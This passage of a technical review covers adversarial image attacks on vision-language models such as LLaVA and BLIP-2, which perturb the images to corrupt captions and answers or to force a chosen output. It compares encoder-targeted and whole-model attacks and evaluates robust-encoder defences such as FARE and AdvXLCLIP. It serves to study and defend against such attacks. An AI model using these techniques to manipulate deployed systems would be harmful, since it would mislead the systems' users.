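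Their results on LLaVA-1.5-7B are consistent with this. At a perturbation size of 4/255, attacking the class token lowered the COCO caption score from 115.5 to 25.5, while attacking the patch vectors lowered it to 7.1. Attacking both was less effective than attacking the patches alone, lowering the score to 10.5. With Euclidean distance instead of cosine, the patch attack lowered the score only to 39.6.

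An encoder attack also works for any task, because its images are made without a question. In the same study, whole-model APGD images made for captioning cut the caption score to 13.1 but left VQAv2 accuracy at 45.9. Those made for VQAv2 cut accuracy to 25.3 but left the caption score at 58.5. With one set of images, the encoder attack cut the caption score to 7.1 and VQAv2 accuracy to 38.4. Attacking all of COCO took an estimated 8.5 hours with the encoder attack, 25.5 with APGD and 41.9 with an ensemble attack. The ensemble did more damage, cutting the caption score to 3.1 and TextVQA accuracy to 0, compared with 10.1 on TextVQA for the encoder attack.

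### Three models under attacks on CLIP and EVA-CLIP

In December 2023, Cui and colleagues published the broadest test of encoder attacks covered here. They tested LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both with the language model Vicuna-13B, and BLIP-2 with FlanT5-XXL. They computed the perturbations on CLIP for LLaVA and on EVA-CLIP for the other two.

Cui and colleagues attacked the match between image and text. For captioning, a text encoder turned the five human captions of each photograph into vectors and averaged them. The attack altered the photograph until it matched its own captions less well than those of other photographs. The vision-language model then wrote a caption for the altered photograph, and scored a point if the most similar human caption in the whole collection belonged to that photograph. Scores on this test are below 40% even for unaltered photographs, because the collection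 contains many similar captions.

The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after PGD at 8/255.

| Task | LLaVA-1.5 | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval by the encoder alone | 57.72 → 10.4 | 64.06 → 1.06 | 64.06 → 1.06 |
| Caption retrieval | 36.58 → 13.1 | 32.34 → 1.4 | 37.82 → 1.9 |
| Naming the main object | 87.51 → 48.25 | 86.47 → 28.64 | 89.89 → 21.09 |
| VQAv2 | 78.43 → 64.38 | 66.94 → 50.60 | 76.07 → 56.33 |
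| POPE (is an object present?) | 85.55 → 73.13 | 77.10 → 62.67 | 82.83 → 64.57 |
| TextVQA | 62.14 → 51.44 | 45.14 → 38.46 | 35.23 → 26.99 |
| ScienceQA | 71.59 → 68.77 | 74.71 → 69.71 | 45.08 → 40.66 |

On caption retrieval, the language model offered almost no protection. Under attack, each system scored about the same as its encoder, and all three scored below 4% at a budget of 51/255, where the perturbation is visible.

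LLaVA appears the most robust of the three, but this may be an artefact of the attack. CLIP compares text with the class token, so the attack changed a vector that LLaVA doesn't use. For the BLIP models, Cui and colleagues took the text vectors from the Q-Former, which was trained to match text with its output. If the image vectors also came from there, the attack went through the connector and changed the input to the language model. EVA-CLIP, the BLIP models' vision encoder, was also more affected than CLIP.

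An attack can sharply lower the encoder's score and still do limited harm to the full system. The Carlini-Wagner attack, as configured here, searches for a change just large enough to rank a wrong text above the right one. At the attack's strong setting, CLIP matched only 0.94% of images to their averaged captions, but LLaVA's caption retrieval fell only from 36.58 to 29.84. The attack had changed CLIP's matches without moving the image features far. APGD showed a milder version of the same effect. It reduced CLIP's matching accuracy more than PGD did but harmed LLaVA slightly less.

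### Why ScienceQA accuracy barely fell

On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science, the three models lost only three to five points. Cui and colleagues suggest that the question may be about something the attack didn't target, or that its text may supply enough context to make up for the damaged picture.

The paper's example of the first explanation is a photograph of two sheep, which the attack pushed away from the text "a photo of a sheep". LLaVA got questions about the animals wrong but still answered questions about the rest of the scene. Across VQAv2, where the attack likewise targeted the main object, accuracy fell most on questions such as "what animal" and "what colour", and only a little on questions starting with "is", "has" or "can".

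Guessing would produce a similar pattern. The question-only model from *Making the V in VQA Matter* also did much better on yes/no questions than on all others. If a model can often answer a question without the image, it will still often answer correctly after the image is attacked, whatever the attack targeted. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that the text of a ScienceQA question is often enough to answer it.

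To test the second explanation, Cui and colleagues returned to the task of naming the main object. They had LLaVA write a one-sentence description of each object class and added the correct class's description to the prompt. Under PGD at 8/255, this raised accuracy from 48.25% to 73.62% for LLaVA and from 28.64% to 87.54% for BLIP-2. But a description of the right object comes close to giving away the answer. Under the strong APGD attack, BLIP-2 reached 98.43%, compared with 97.67% on clean images with the same description. Higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones suggests that the model is copying from the prompt, as Cui and colleagues also suspect.

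They also tried a version that doesn't reveal the answer. They asked the model about each of 20 candidate classes in turn, always with the matching description, and picked the class with the highest confidence. LLaVA then fell from 98.42% to 65.30% on COCO, a relative drop of 34%, compared with 45% for the plain question. Some protection remains, although choosing among 20 candidates is also an easier task.

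### Testing that reading against a model without the image

Cui and colleagues don't report ScienceQA scores without the image, so their results can't separate robustness from guessing. If LLaVA could answer 40% of the questions without the image, it would have kept 91% of what the image contributes, but if it could answer 65%, it would have kept only 57%. The second case looks more plausible given the results under strong attacks. With APGD at 51/255, EVA-CLIP matched no images to their captions, but BLIP-2 still scored 72.88% on ScienceQA, less than two points below its clean result.

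A model that sees only the question scores 44.26% on VQAv2, which can serve as a rough baseline for accuracy without the image. Under PGD at 8/255, LLaVA kept about 59% of its accuracy above this baseline, InstructBLIP 38% and BLIP-2 28%. At 51/255, LLaVA kept 20%, and the other two scored slightly below the question-only model. The drops that Cui and colleagues describe as decent robustness look considerably worse when the baseline is subtracted.

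Captions can't be guessed in this way, which probably explains much of the contrast between captioning and question answering. Mei and colleagues suggest a different cause. They found that LLaVA's output tokens gave the image tokens an attention weight of 0.10 and the instruction 0.35 when captioning, compared with 0.08 and 0.47 when answering VQAv2 questions. The difference for image tokens is small, and attention weights are only an indirect sign of what a model relies on.

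### The same tasks under whole-model attacks

Text context did not make the tested models robust when the attack targeted the answer itself. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, ran PGD through whole models to make the correct answer letter less likely, with a budget of 16 (presumably 16/255) and up to 200 steps. When LLaVA-1.5-7B answered ScienceQA questions directly, its accuracy fell from 83.17% to 1.13%. MiniGPT-4 (7B) fell from 66.28% to 1.17% and OpenFlamingo from 34.55% to 3.66%.

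The clean figures aren't ordinary accuracies, because Wang and colleagues kept only questions that each model had answered correctly when it reasoned first. They had also fine-tuned LLaVA to reason this way. Neither detail explains a fall to 1%, far below random guessing. The perturbed image overrode text that may well have been sufficient on its own. Wang and colleagues' perturbation budget was double the normal setting of Cui and colleagues, whose strong setting was more than three times as large as Wang's budget and still left LLaVA at 64.75%. The difference in results comes mostly from what each attack targeted.

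Results on VQAv2 support the same conclusion and allow a comparison at a fixed model size. *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) attacked a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA through the whole model.

| Attack on LLaVA with Vicuna-13B | What the attack targeted | Steps | VQAv2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, APGD at 8/255 | match between image and object name in CLIP | 20 | 78.43 → 67.41 |
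| Mei and colleagues, PGD at 4/255 | CLIP's patch vectors | 100 | 75.6 → 37.6 |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues, APGD at 8/255 | the answer, through the whole model | 100 | 75.39 → 33.56 |

With half the budget, an attack on the patch vectors did nearly as much damage as whole-model APGD, without using Vicuna. The studies differ in samples and number of steps, but a 30-point gap is too large for sampling to explain. Much of the resilience that Cui and colleagues observed on VQAv2 seems to come from their choice of target. Mei and colleagues also tried adding the language model's hidden states to their objective. The attack then took nearly four times as long but was no more effective, with a COCO score at 4/255 of 7.3 instead of 7.1. Whole-model attacks can still do more damage when they are strong enough, since APGD-Ensemble reduces LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on VQAv2 to 0.

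### Four encoders with the same language model

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also compared vision-language models that share Vicuna-7B as the language model but have different encoders. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images with text, DINOv2 on images alone, and the fourth encoder on classifying the labelled photographs of ImageNet. All four take images of 224 × 224 pixels, but they differ somewhat in size and patch size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training data.

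The attacks went through the whole model on 1,000 examples per task. FGSM is the single-step attack, and APGD ran for 100 steps.

| Encoder | COCO clean | COCO, FGSM 8/255 | COCO, APGD 8/255 | VQAv2 clean | VQAv2, FGSM 8/255 | VQAv2, APGD 8/255 | VQAv2, APGD 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 116.35 | 94.18 | 6.32 | 73.89 | 57.85 | 27.56 | 23.84 |
| SigLIP | 118.69 | 94.09 | 7.32 | 74.49 | 60.63 | 30.38 | 23.50 |
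| DINOv2 | 104.84 | 81.81 | 2.09 | 64.80 | 46.24 | 22.47 | 20.73 |
| ImageNet | 101.59 | 69.13 | 2.74 | 68.36 | 46.13 | 20.79 | 18.99 |

Under FGSM, CLIP scores 25 points higher than the ImageNet encoder on COCO. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that CLIP and SigLIP benefit because they were trained on a wider range of internet images. APGD removes nearly all of this advantage. At 8/255, the four caption scores lie between 2 and 7, and the VQAv2 scores are all far below that of the question-only model.

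CLIP and SigLIP still score a few points higher on VQAv2 than DINOv2 and the ImageNet encoder, but they also started higher. At 16/255, the relative drop is 68% for CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, and 72% for the ImageNet encoder. SigLIP's lead of about three points over CLIP at 8/255 is roughly the size of the sampling error and disappears at 16/255. None of these attacks was an ensemble, so the remaining differences may partly reflect how well APGD worked on each encoder.

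At 4/255 under APGD, the COCO score was 87.07 with CLIP, 59.67 with SigLIP, 5.24 with the ImageNet encoder and 2.45 with DINOv2. The first two figures are doubtful because the attack probably failed to find perturbations that exist. Mei and colleagues ran APGD at the same budget on LLaVA-1.5-7B with CLIP and got 13.1, and they got 7.1 with their encoder attack. On TextVQA, ordinary PGD reduced the score of Bhagwatkar's CLIP model to 6.73, while APGD, which is supposed to be stronger, reduced it only to 19.03.

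### Resolution and combined encoders

Larger inputs give the attacker more values to change (442,368 at 384 × 384 pixels, compared with 150,528 at 224 × 224) and also give the model more detail. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that resolution had no consistent effect on robustness. Under APGD at 8/255, going from 224 to 336 pixels raised CLIP's COCO score from 6.32 to 12.54 but lowered its VQAv2 accuracy from 27.56% to 26.73%. Going from 224 to 384 pixels lowered SigLIP's COCO score from 7.32 to 6.90 but raised its VQAv2 accuracy from 30.38% to 31.21%.

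Higher resolution improves accuracy on clean images, but most of the gain disappears under attack. SigLIP's accuracy on TextVQA, where small print matters, rose from 38.82% to 55.05% with the higher resolution. Under APGD, it was 5.30% at the lower resolution and 6.73% at the higher. The higher-resolution CLIP model scored slightly higher on COCO at 16/255 (13.88) than at 8/255 (12.54), which again points to an imperfect attack.

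Some models use two encoders, and the second might correct the first. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested this on models that combine DINOv2 with CLIP or SigLIP. They perturbed only the image given to DINOv2 and gave the other encoder the clean image, a setup that favours the defender.

| Model | COCO clean | COCO, APGD 8/255 | VQAv2 clean | VQAv2, APGD 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 attacked, CLIP clean | 113.75 | 5.99 | 74.35 | 30.29 |
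| DINOv2 attacked, SigLIP clean | 125.94 | 25.23 | 79.39 | 37.75 |

The clean CLIP features hardly helped, and the combined model captioned no better than a CLIP model under direct attack. SigLIP helped more, but the model still lost 80% of its caption score. Vicuna receives features from both encoders and isn't trained to tell which ones to ignore when they conflict. The experiment isolates the effect of one compromised encoder and doesn't simulate a realistic attack, in which both encoders would receive the same altered photograph.

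### Encoders trained as part of the model

Many newer models don't use a frozen public encoder, and some evidence suggests that their encoders are harder to attack. Mei and colleagues attacked the encoders of two 2023 models, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, with a budget of 16/255. mPLUG-Owl2's COCO score fell from 132.3 to 9.1, and Qwen-VL's fell from 138.5 to 19.3. LLaVA's score fell to 7.1 with a budget of only 4/255. But an attack developed on CLIP may work better on CLIP, and these models also differ from LLaVA in their connectors and language models.

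*Corrupted but Correct* (Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose encoder has 32 layers and mostly limits attention to small windows of the image. The study tried to make the model caption 200 COCO photographs as "A coconut," using 500 PGD steps aimed at the encoder and another 500 through the full model, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The word "coconut" appeared in the model's own output for only 38 photographs. The attack often worked on photographs of trucks and trains but never on those of birds or beds, and the texture of the objects was almost no help in predicting whether it would succeed.

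Arokiaraj and colleagues then measured how highly the model ranked "coconut" among its 152,064 possible tokens at each stage. Where the image enters the language model, the attack had raised the word's rank by 5,724 places for the vulnerable photographs and by 3,619 for a sample of the resistant ones. By the last layer, the word ranked 3,754 places higher for the vulnerable photographs but 1,580 places lower for the resistant ones, compared with their clean versions. The paper concludes that the attack affects the encoder about equally in both cases and that the outcome depends on the language model.

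The evidence supports a weaker claim. At the encoder's output, the shift was already more than 50% larger for the vulnerable photographs than for the others, and a simple classifier could separate the two groups fairly well. But the study had sorted the photographs largely by how well the encoder stage of the attack had worked, a circularity that Arokiaraj and colleagues acknowledge for the classifier. There also appears to be a measurement fault, because the rank of "coconut" after the word "A" was exactly 3,488 for all 200 photographs, clean or attacked. The paper calls this an architectural constant, but the rank should vary at least somewhat if the model was using the image.

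The language model may well suppress part of the damage, especially when an attacker wants one specific and unlikely phrase. The encoder still matters, because replacing it with one trained to resist attack protects LLaVA considerably. Testing a single model can't show whether Qwen's encoder is harder to attack than CLIP. That would require testing Qwen's encoder, SigLIP 2 and InternViT with the same language model, as in the comparison by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, but with attacks strong enough to expose the failures that APGD missed there.

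## Replacing the vision encoder with one trained to resist attack

If the vision encoder is LLaVA's weak point, a more robust encoder should protect the model even when nothing else changes. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B by replacing CLIP with a copy they had trained further on attacked images, leaving the connector and Vicuna unchanged. Under a strong sequence of attacks at 4/255, this replacement alone raised VQAv2 accuracy from 0 to 30.5%.

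Later studies used encoders whose features an already trained LLaVA couldn't use, so researchers also had to retrain the connector and the language model. This made the experiments less controlled but produced much more robust models.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on average over the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small on the worst version of each image within the budget:

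$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\right)\right].$$

The inner maximum is an untargeted attack on the network $f_\theta$, and the outer minimum is training. In practice, PGD runs a few steps against the current weights for each batch of images, and the training algorithm then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. The next batch needs a new attack because the updated weights are vulnerable to different perturbations.

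A PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so three PGD steps per batch roughly quadruple the computation. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, put the extra computation at five to ten times that of normal training. Repeating CLIP's training this way would take a great deal of computation, so the first defences only briefly fine-tuned the trained network.

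A few PGD steps find only an approximate maximum, so a network can learn to resist this weak attack and still fail against a longer one.

### TeCoA and FARE

TeCoA, a method by Mao and colleagues, adjusts CLIP using ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. It turns each class name into a caption $t_k$, such as "A photo of a sheep", and CLIP's text encoder $\psi$ turns the caption into a vector. The loss is small when the image vector $\phi(x)$ points in the direction of the right caption and away from the others:

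$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}, \quad f_k(x) = \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)).$$

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses. Training uses only ImageNet's classes, so it can distort the features of anything else. The cosine also doesn't depend on the image vector's length, so training may change that length without penalty. LLaVA uses the features without rescaling them, and its connector wasn't trained on the altered lengths.

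Their own method, FARE, needs neither labels nor captions. It uses the original CLIP's features of the clean image as the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\right\|_2^2.$$

Here $\phi$ is the encoder being trained and $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is the frozen original. The budget includes $\delta = 0$, so the loss can be small only if the new encoder also reproduces CLIP's features on the clean image. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this also preserves the match with captions. For example, if CLIP's vector for an image has length 10 and the new vector is at distance 1 from it, the cosine with any caption changes by at most 0.2.

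In these formulas, $\phi(x)$ is the single vector that CLIP compares with captions, whereas LLaVA uses the patch vectors. The loss doesn't tie the patch vectors directly to their old values, which may be one reason LLaVA loses some accuracy on clean images after the swap.

FARE trains for two passes over ImageNet with ten PGD steps per batch, which takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The superscript gives the maximum perturbation used in training, so FARE⁴ was trained at 4/255 and FARE² at 2/255.

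Malik and colleagues describe two methods related to FARE. Like FARE, Sim-CLIP trains CLIP on attacked images while keeping its features close to the original ones. AdPO uses preference optimisation, a technique also used to train chatbots, to make the encoder favour correct outputs on clean images and reject adversarial ones.

### The same LLaVA with five encoders

The table shows what happened when Schlarmann and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B without retraining the rest.

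| Encoder | COCO clean | COCO 4/255 | VQAv2 clean | VQAv2 4/255 | TextVQA clean | TextVQA 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA² | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 21.8 | 24.1 | 8.8 |
| FARE² | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 | 31.9 | 9.1 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 | 20.7 | 9.3 |
| FARE⁴ | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 | 27.6 | 10.9 |

On attacked VQAv2 images, FARE⁴ and TeCoA⁴ score too closely for 500 samples to show which is better. FARE's advantage is mostly on clean images, as its design would suggest, but it still loses some of CLIP's accuracy on them. When Schlarmann and colleagues used the encoders alone to classify images from 13 datasets other than ImageNet, average accuracy was 73.1% with CLIP, 61.1% with FARE⁴ and 54.2% with TeCoA⁴. On satellite photographs, accuracy fell from 62.6% with CLIP to 18.3% with FARE⁴.

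The attacked VQAv2 scores are all below the 44.26% that a model can reach from the questions alone. FARE⁴ makes it harder for an attacker to force wrong answers, but by this measure LLaVA still gets no benefit from the image in the worst case.

Robust encoders resist attacks much better when the attacker wants one exact sentence. LLaVA produced the attacker's text every time with ordinary CLIP, but never with FARE⁴ or TeCoA⁴ in 150 attempts at 2/255 or another 150 at 4/255. The encoders trained at 2/255 failed in 2.0% (FARE²) and 3.3% (TeCoA²) of attempts at 4/255. Zero successes in 150 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of about 2%.

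The swap also works in a model with cross-attention. OpenFlamingo-9B uses the same CLIP encoder, and FARE⁴ raised its COCO score at 4/255 from 1.1 to 22.8 and its VQAv2 accuracy from 0 to 21.0%. On clean images, it lowered the scores by 5.6 points on COCO and 2.4 on VQAv2.

### Choosing an encoder by how well it maps onto CLIP

Encoders from FARE, Sim-CLIP and AdPO have to stay compatible with CLIP so that they work in a vision-language model that is already trained. Malik and colleagues argue that this requirement limits how robust the encoders can become. They instead used encoders that others had trained on attacked images without requiring compatibility with CLIP, and ran LLaVA's usual two training stages to fit the connector and Vicuna to each one.

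The candidate encoders were either medium-sized networks such as ViT-B/16, trained only on attacked ImageNet photographs, or the much larger AdvXL-H (632 million parameters) and AdvXL-G (about a billion). The AdvXL models were first trained to match attacked web images with captions, then on attacked ImageNet photographs.

Training LLaVA for every candidate would be expensive, so Malik and colleagues began with a cheaper test. They froze both the candidate $\phi_r$ and CLIP's encoder $\phi_c$ and trained a single matrix $W$ to turn the candidate's features into CLIP's:

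$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(W) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left(1 - \cos\left(\phi_c(x_i),\, W\phi_r(x_i)\right)\right),$$

where $B$ is the number of images in a batch. The translated features can then be compared with CLIP's caption vectors, so the candidate can name objects that it never had labels for. Malik and colleagues measured how often it still named them correctly after ten PGD steps at 1/255. If a simple matrix can translate the features and they remain useful under attack, LLaVA's connector can probably learn to use them too.

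Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) ran nearly the same test in *Robust-LLaVA*, an earlier paper from the same group. The two AdvXL encoders kept between 40% and 85% accuracy depending on the dataset, while the medium-sized ones stayed below 60% on every dataset. The ranking held once the encoders were part of LLaVA, but the test separated only a few very different encoders, so it may be less useful for choosing between two good ones.

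### Results with encoders trained on attacked web images

Malik and colleagues also included AdvXLCLIP-L, which was trained on attacked web images with captions but without the ImageNet stage. It is the same size as LLaVA's usual CLIP encoder, so size doesn't affect the comparison between them. The table gives averages over two captioning datasets (COCO and Flickr30k) and four question-answering datasets (VQAv2, TextVQA, VizWiz and OKVQA). The attack is APGD-Ensemble at 8/255.

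| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.34 | 1.09 | 54.55 | 0 |
| FARE⁴ | 87.56 | 13.03 | 48.54 | 14.19 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 85.63 | 11.18 | 46.37 | 13.12 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.33 | 7.26 | 36.60 | 10.12 |
| AdvXL-H | 82.89 | 32.93 | 44.58 | 21.28 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.71 | 34.39 | 45.81 | 22.40 |
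| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.10 | 41.57 | 51.86 | 25.92 |

AdvXLCLIP-L beats FARE⁴ in every column. On captions, after a single APGD run at 8/255, AdvXLCLIP-L averages 64.10 and FARE⁴ 38.98, a ratio of about 1.6. The stronger ensemble attack raises the ratio to more than 3, so testing with the single run alone would have understated AdvXLCLIP-L's lead.

The attack still cuts AdvXLCLIP-L's caption score by more than half and lowers its VQAv2 accuracy from 72.38% to 37.60%, which is again below that of the question-only model.

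Malik and colleagues conclude that large-scale adversarial training on images with text matters most, and that training on images alone isn't enough. The first claim is well supported, but the evidence for the second comes from ViT-B/16, which is also a smaller network trained on far less data. A fairer test would use an encoder of AdvXL's size, trained on as many attacked images but without captions.

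The ImageNet stage of training seems to have hurt both robustness and performance on clean images. AdvXL-H went through this stage, while AdvXLCLIP-H was trained on captions alone. Under the ensemble attack, AdvXL-H scored 43.90 on COCO and AdvXLCLIP-H scored 57.23. AdvXLCLIP-H also did better on clean images.

The paper is less clear about how FARE⁴ and Sim-CLIP⁴ were added to LLaVA. It calls them plug-and-play baselines, but it also describes the whole comparison as standard two-stage LLaVA training. If the researchers swapped in these two encoders without retraining the connector and language model, part of AdvXLCLIP-L's lead comes from having both trained to work with it.

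Malik and colleagues repeated the comparison in OpenFlamingo with MPT-7B as the language model. AdvXLCLIP-L did better than CLIP and FARE⁴ on every task, which suggests that the benefit isn't specific to LLaVA's connector. However, they report the average of each model's clean and attacked scores. A model that scores 80 and 0 has the same average as one that scores 40 and 40, so the average is a poor measure of how robust OpenFlamingo became.

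Adding a robust encoder without removing CLIP barely helps. *Robust-LLaVA* gave LLaVA both AdvXL-G and CLIP, each with its own connector, and attacked the image that both encoders received. Under single APGD at 4/255, the COCO score was 93.21 with AdvXL-G alone, 12.35 with CLIP alone and 18.07 with both. Of the models that paired AdvXL-G with another encoder, this one had the best captions on clean images (125.94), presumably because Vicuna had learned to rely on CLIP's more detailed features, which would also have let the attack change its output.

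### Adversarial training of the rest of the model

Adversarial training can also be applied to LLaVA as a whole, as Malik and colleagues did during instruction tuning, its second training stage. For each example, they used three PGD steps at 4/255 to make the correct answer less likely, then trained the connector and Vicuna to give that answer anyway while keeping the encoder frozen.

With ordinary CLIP, this made LLaVA worse. The average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and question accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Under the ensemble attack, both remained close to zero. Even under single APGD at 8/255, the caption score fell from 5.06 to 1.84. *Double Visual Defense* describes the same experiment as ending in "a completely crashed model".

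Malik and colleagues explain that CLIP's features are so fragile that training on attacked images disrupts the link between vision and language. If a perturbed photograph of sheep produces features that resemble those of a bus, Vicuna is trained to answer "sheep" for bus-like features but "bus" for photographs of real buses. Vicuna can't learn a consistent rule from this, but it can lower its loss by relying less on the image. Consistent with this explanation, accuracy on clean VQAv2 images fell from 75.46% to 48.96%, not far above what a model achieves without seeing the image. The model still used images to some extent, since it scored 77.38 on clean COCO captions.

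With AdvXLCLIP-L, the features of a perturbed sheep still resemble those of a sheep, and the same training helped:

| LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| Adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

The gain of 4.3 points on attacked questions is probably larger than the sampling error, since it is an average across 2,000 questions. The gain on attacked captions is small, and the score on clean captions falls by about twice as much. Most of the protection comes from the encoder.

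Updating the encoder during this stage, instead of freezing it, lowered the attacked caption score from 43.5 to 35.1. Training with three PGD steps on LLaVA's relatively small instruction dataset seems to have eroded the robustness that the encoder had gained from far more data. Using more PGD steps didn't clearly help. With a frozen encoder, the attacked caption score was 42.1 after training with one step, 43.5 with three and 42.7 with five.

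### Adding random noise to the image

A model's owner can also leave LLaVA unchanged and add random noise to every incoming image, which brought LLaVA with ordinary CLIP to roughly the level of the robust models. To examine how this works, Malik and colleagues compared the connector's outputs for attacked images and their clean originals. With ordinary CLIP, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.53, and noise raised it to 0.71. Noise barely changed the features of clean images. The perturbation apparently depends on a precise pattern of pixel values, which random noise disrupts more than it disrupts the picture.

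With AdvXLCLIP-L and adversarial instruction tuning, the features' cosine similarity was about 0.95 before noise was added, and noise hardly changed it. But similar features don't guarantee a correct answer. The ensemble attack at 8/255 cut this model's COCO score from 112.79 to 56.16.

The robust encoders were tested against an attacker with full access to the model being attacked. Noise doesn't help against such an attacker who adapts to it, so similar scores don't mean equal protection. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend noise only as a practical measure against attackers who know less.

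### Why the published defences can't be ranked

FARE⁴ is the baseline defence in several papers, and its scores depend heavily on the set-up. The three rows below all give scores for COCO captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B with FARE⁴ at 4/255.

| Study | Attack | Difference in set-up | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | ensemble | encoder swapped into the finished LLaVA | 102.4 | 40.9 |
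| *Robust-LLaVA* | ensemble | LLaVA fully fine-tuned | 117.26 | 35.14 |
| Malik and colleagues, 2026 | single APGD | FARE⁴ retrained at 336 × 336 pixels | 108.69 | 67.22 |

The choice of attack affects the reported score most. *Robust-LLaVA* also ran single APGD at 4/255, and its FARE⁴ model scored 61.07, compared with 35.14 under the ensemble. A defence that scores 60 under single APGD could therefore be much weaker than one that scores 45 under the ensemble.

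Image resolution also differs. The original FARE and Sim-CLIP encoders were trained on 224 × 224 images, while LLaVA-1.5 uses 336 × 336, so Malik and colleagues retrained both encoders for their 2026 comparison. That paper used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights in the language model, for its main results and full fine-tuning for some results in its appendix. The Sim-CLIP⁴ scores are identical in both, so a single table may mix training methods.

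*Robust-LLaVA* tested AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G before the group turned to AdvXLCLIP-L. Under the ensemble attack at 8/255, AdvXL-G scored 47.12 on COCO and 34.52% on VQAv2, compared with 18.03 and 21.96% for FARE⁴. In 75 targeted attacks at the same budget, AdvXL-G never produced the attacker's text, while FARE⁴ did so in 12% of attempts and Sim-CLIP⁴ in 2.67%. The 2026 paper, however, describes targeted attacks at 8/255 as largely successful against FARE⁴.

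*Double Visual Defense* trained an encoder, ΔCLIP, on attacked web images from the start. Training began with 112 × 112 images and two PGD steps, moved to 224 × 224 with three steps, and finished at 336 × 336 with four. As a standalone ImageNet classifier, ΔCLIP reached 74.8% accuracy on clean images and 60.0% on images attacked at 4/255. FARE⁴ reached 70.8% and 35.4%, and TeCoA⁴ reached 74.9% and 42.5%.

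A LLaVA model with ΔCLIP and adversarial instruction tuning improved robustness over earlier defences by about 30% in captioning and 20% in question answering, according to the paper. But these gains don't come from the training method alone, because ΔCLIP is a ViT-H, about twice the size of the ViT-L encoders behind FARE and TeCoA. They also can't be compared with the gains of AdvXLCLIP-L over FARE⁴, which were measured with encoders of equal size and a budget of 8/255.

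Ordinary pixel attacks on the paper's most robust LLaVA also sometimes produced readable text in the image, though they were not designed to write words. This may be because meaningless patterns no longer affect the encoder much, so the gradient favours meaningful changes, and text is an efficient way to change the model's output.

AdPO did better than FARE on both clean and attacked images in the 2026 comparison, but Malik and colleagues found it similarly limited under the ensemble attack.

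### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust encoders lose the most accuracy on questions that require reading. The table shows Malik and colleagues' scores on clean images, with the loss relative to ordinary CLIP in brackets.

| Encoder | COCO | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.30 | 75.46 | 42.86 |
| FARE⁴ | 108.69 (10%) | 67.10 (11%) | 31.0 (28%) |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 106.80 (12%) | 65.08 (14%) | 24.86 (42%) |
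| AdvXL-G | 108.42 (11%) | 67.50 (11%) | 22.64 (47%) |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.31 (1%) | 72.38 (4%) | 38.98 (9%) |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial instruction tuning | 112.79 (7%) | 67.64 (10%) | 36.32 (15%) |

The encoders that lost a quarter or more of their TextVQA score had all trained on attacked ImageNet photographs. ImageNet labels name objects, so this training gives an encoder little reason to keep the fine strokes that distinguish one letter from another. Consistent with this, AdvXL-H, which went through the ImageNet stage, scored 20.96 on clean TextVQA images, while AdvXLCLIP-H, which did not, scored 42.26, almost the same as CLIP. Web captions repeat words that appear in the picture more often than ImageNet labels do, which may help an encoder learn to read.

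Reading text in images also remains easy to attack. AdvXLCLIP-L's TextVQA accuracy falls from 38.98% to 16.44% under the ensemble attack at 8/255, and FARE⁴'s falls from 31.0% to 5.66%.

Robust encoders also make LLaVA worse at identifying which objects are present. On POPE, LLaVA's F1 score (which penalizes both missed objects and false alarms) was 86.35 with CLIP, 77.06 with FARE⁴, 83.42 with AdvXLCLIP-L and 84.80 after adversarial instruction tuning.

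A benchmark that depends little on the image, such as ScienceQA, can make the loss of accuracy from a robust encoder seem smaller. Schlarmann and colleagues found that ScienceQA accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 62.3% with FARE⁴, and concluded that the robust encoder doesn't harm reasoning. The result is weak evidence of how much visual information FARE⁴ preserves.

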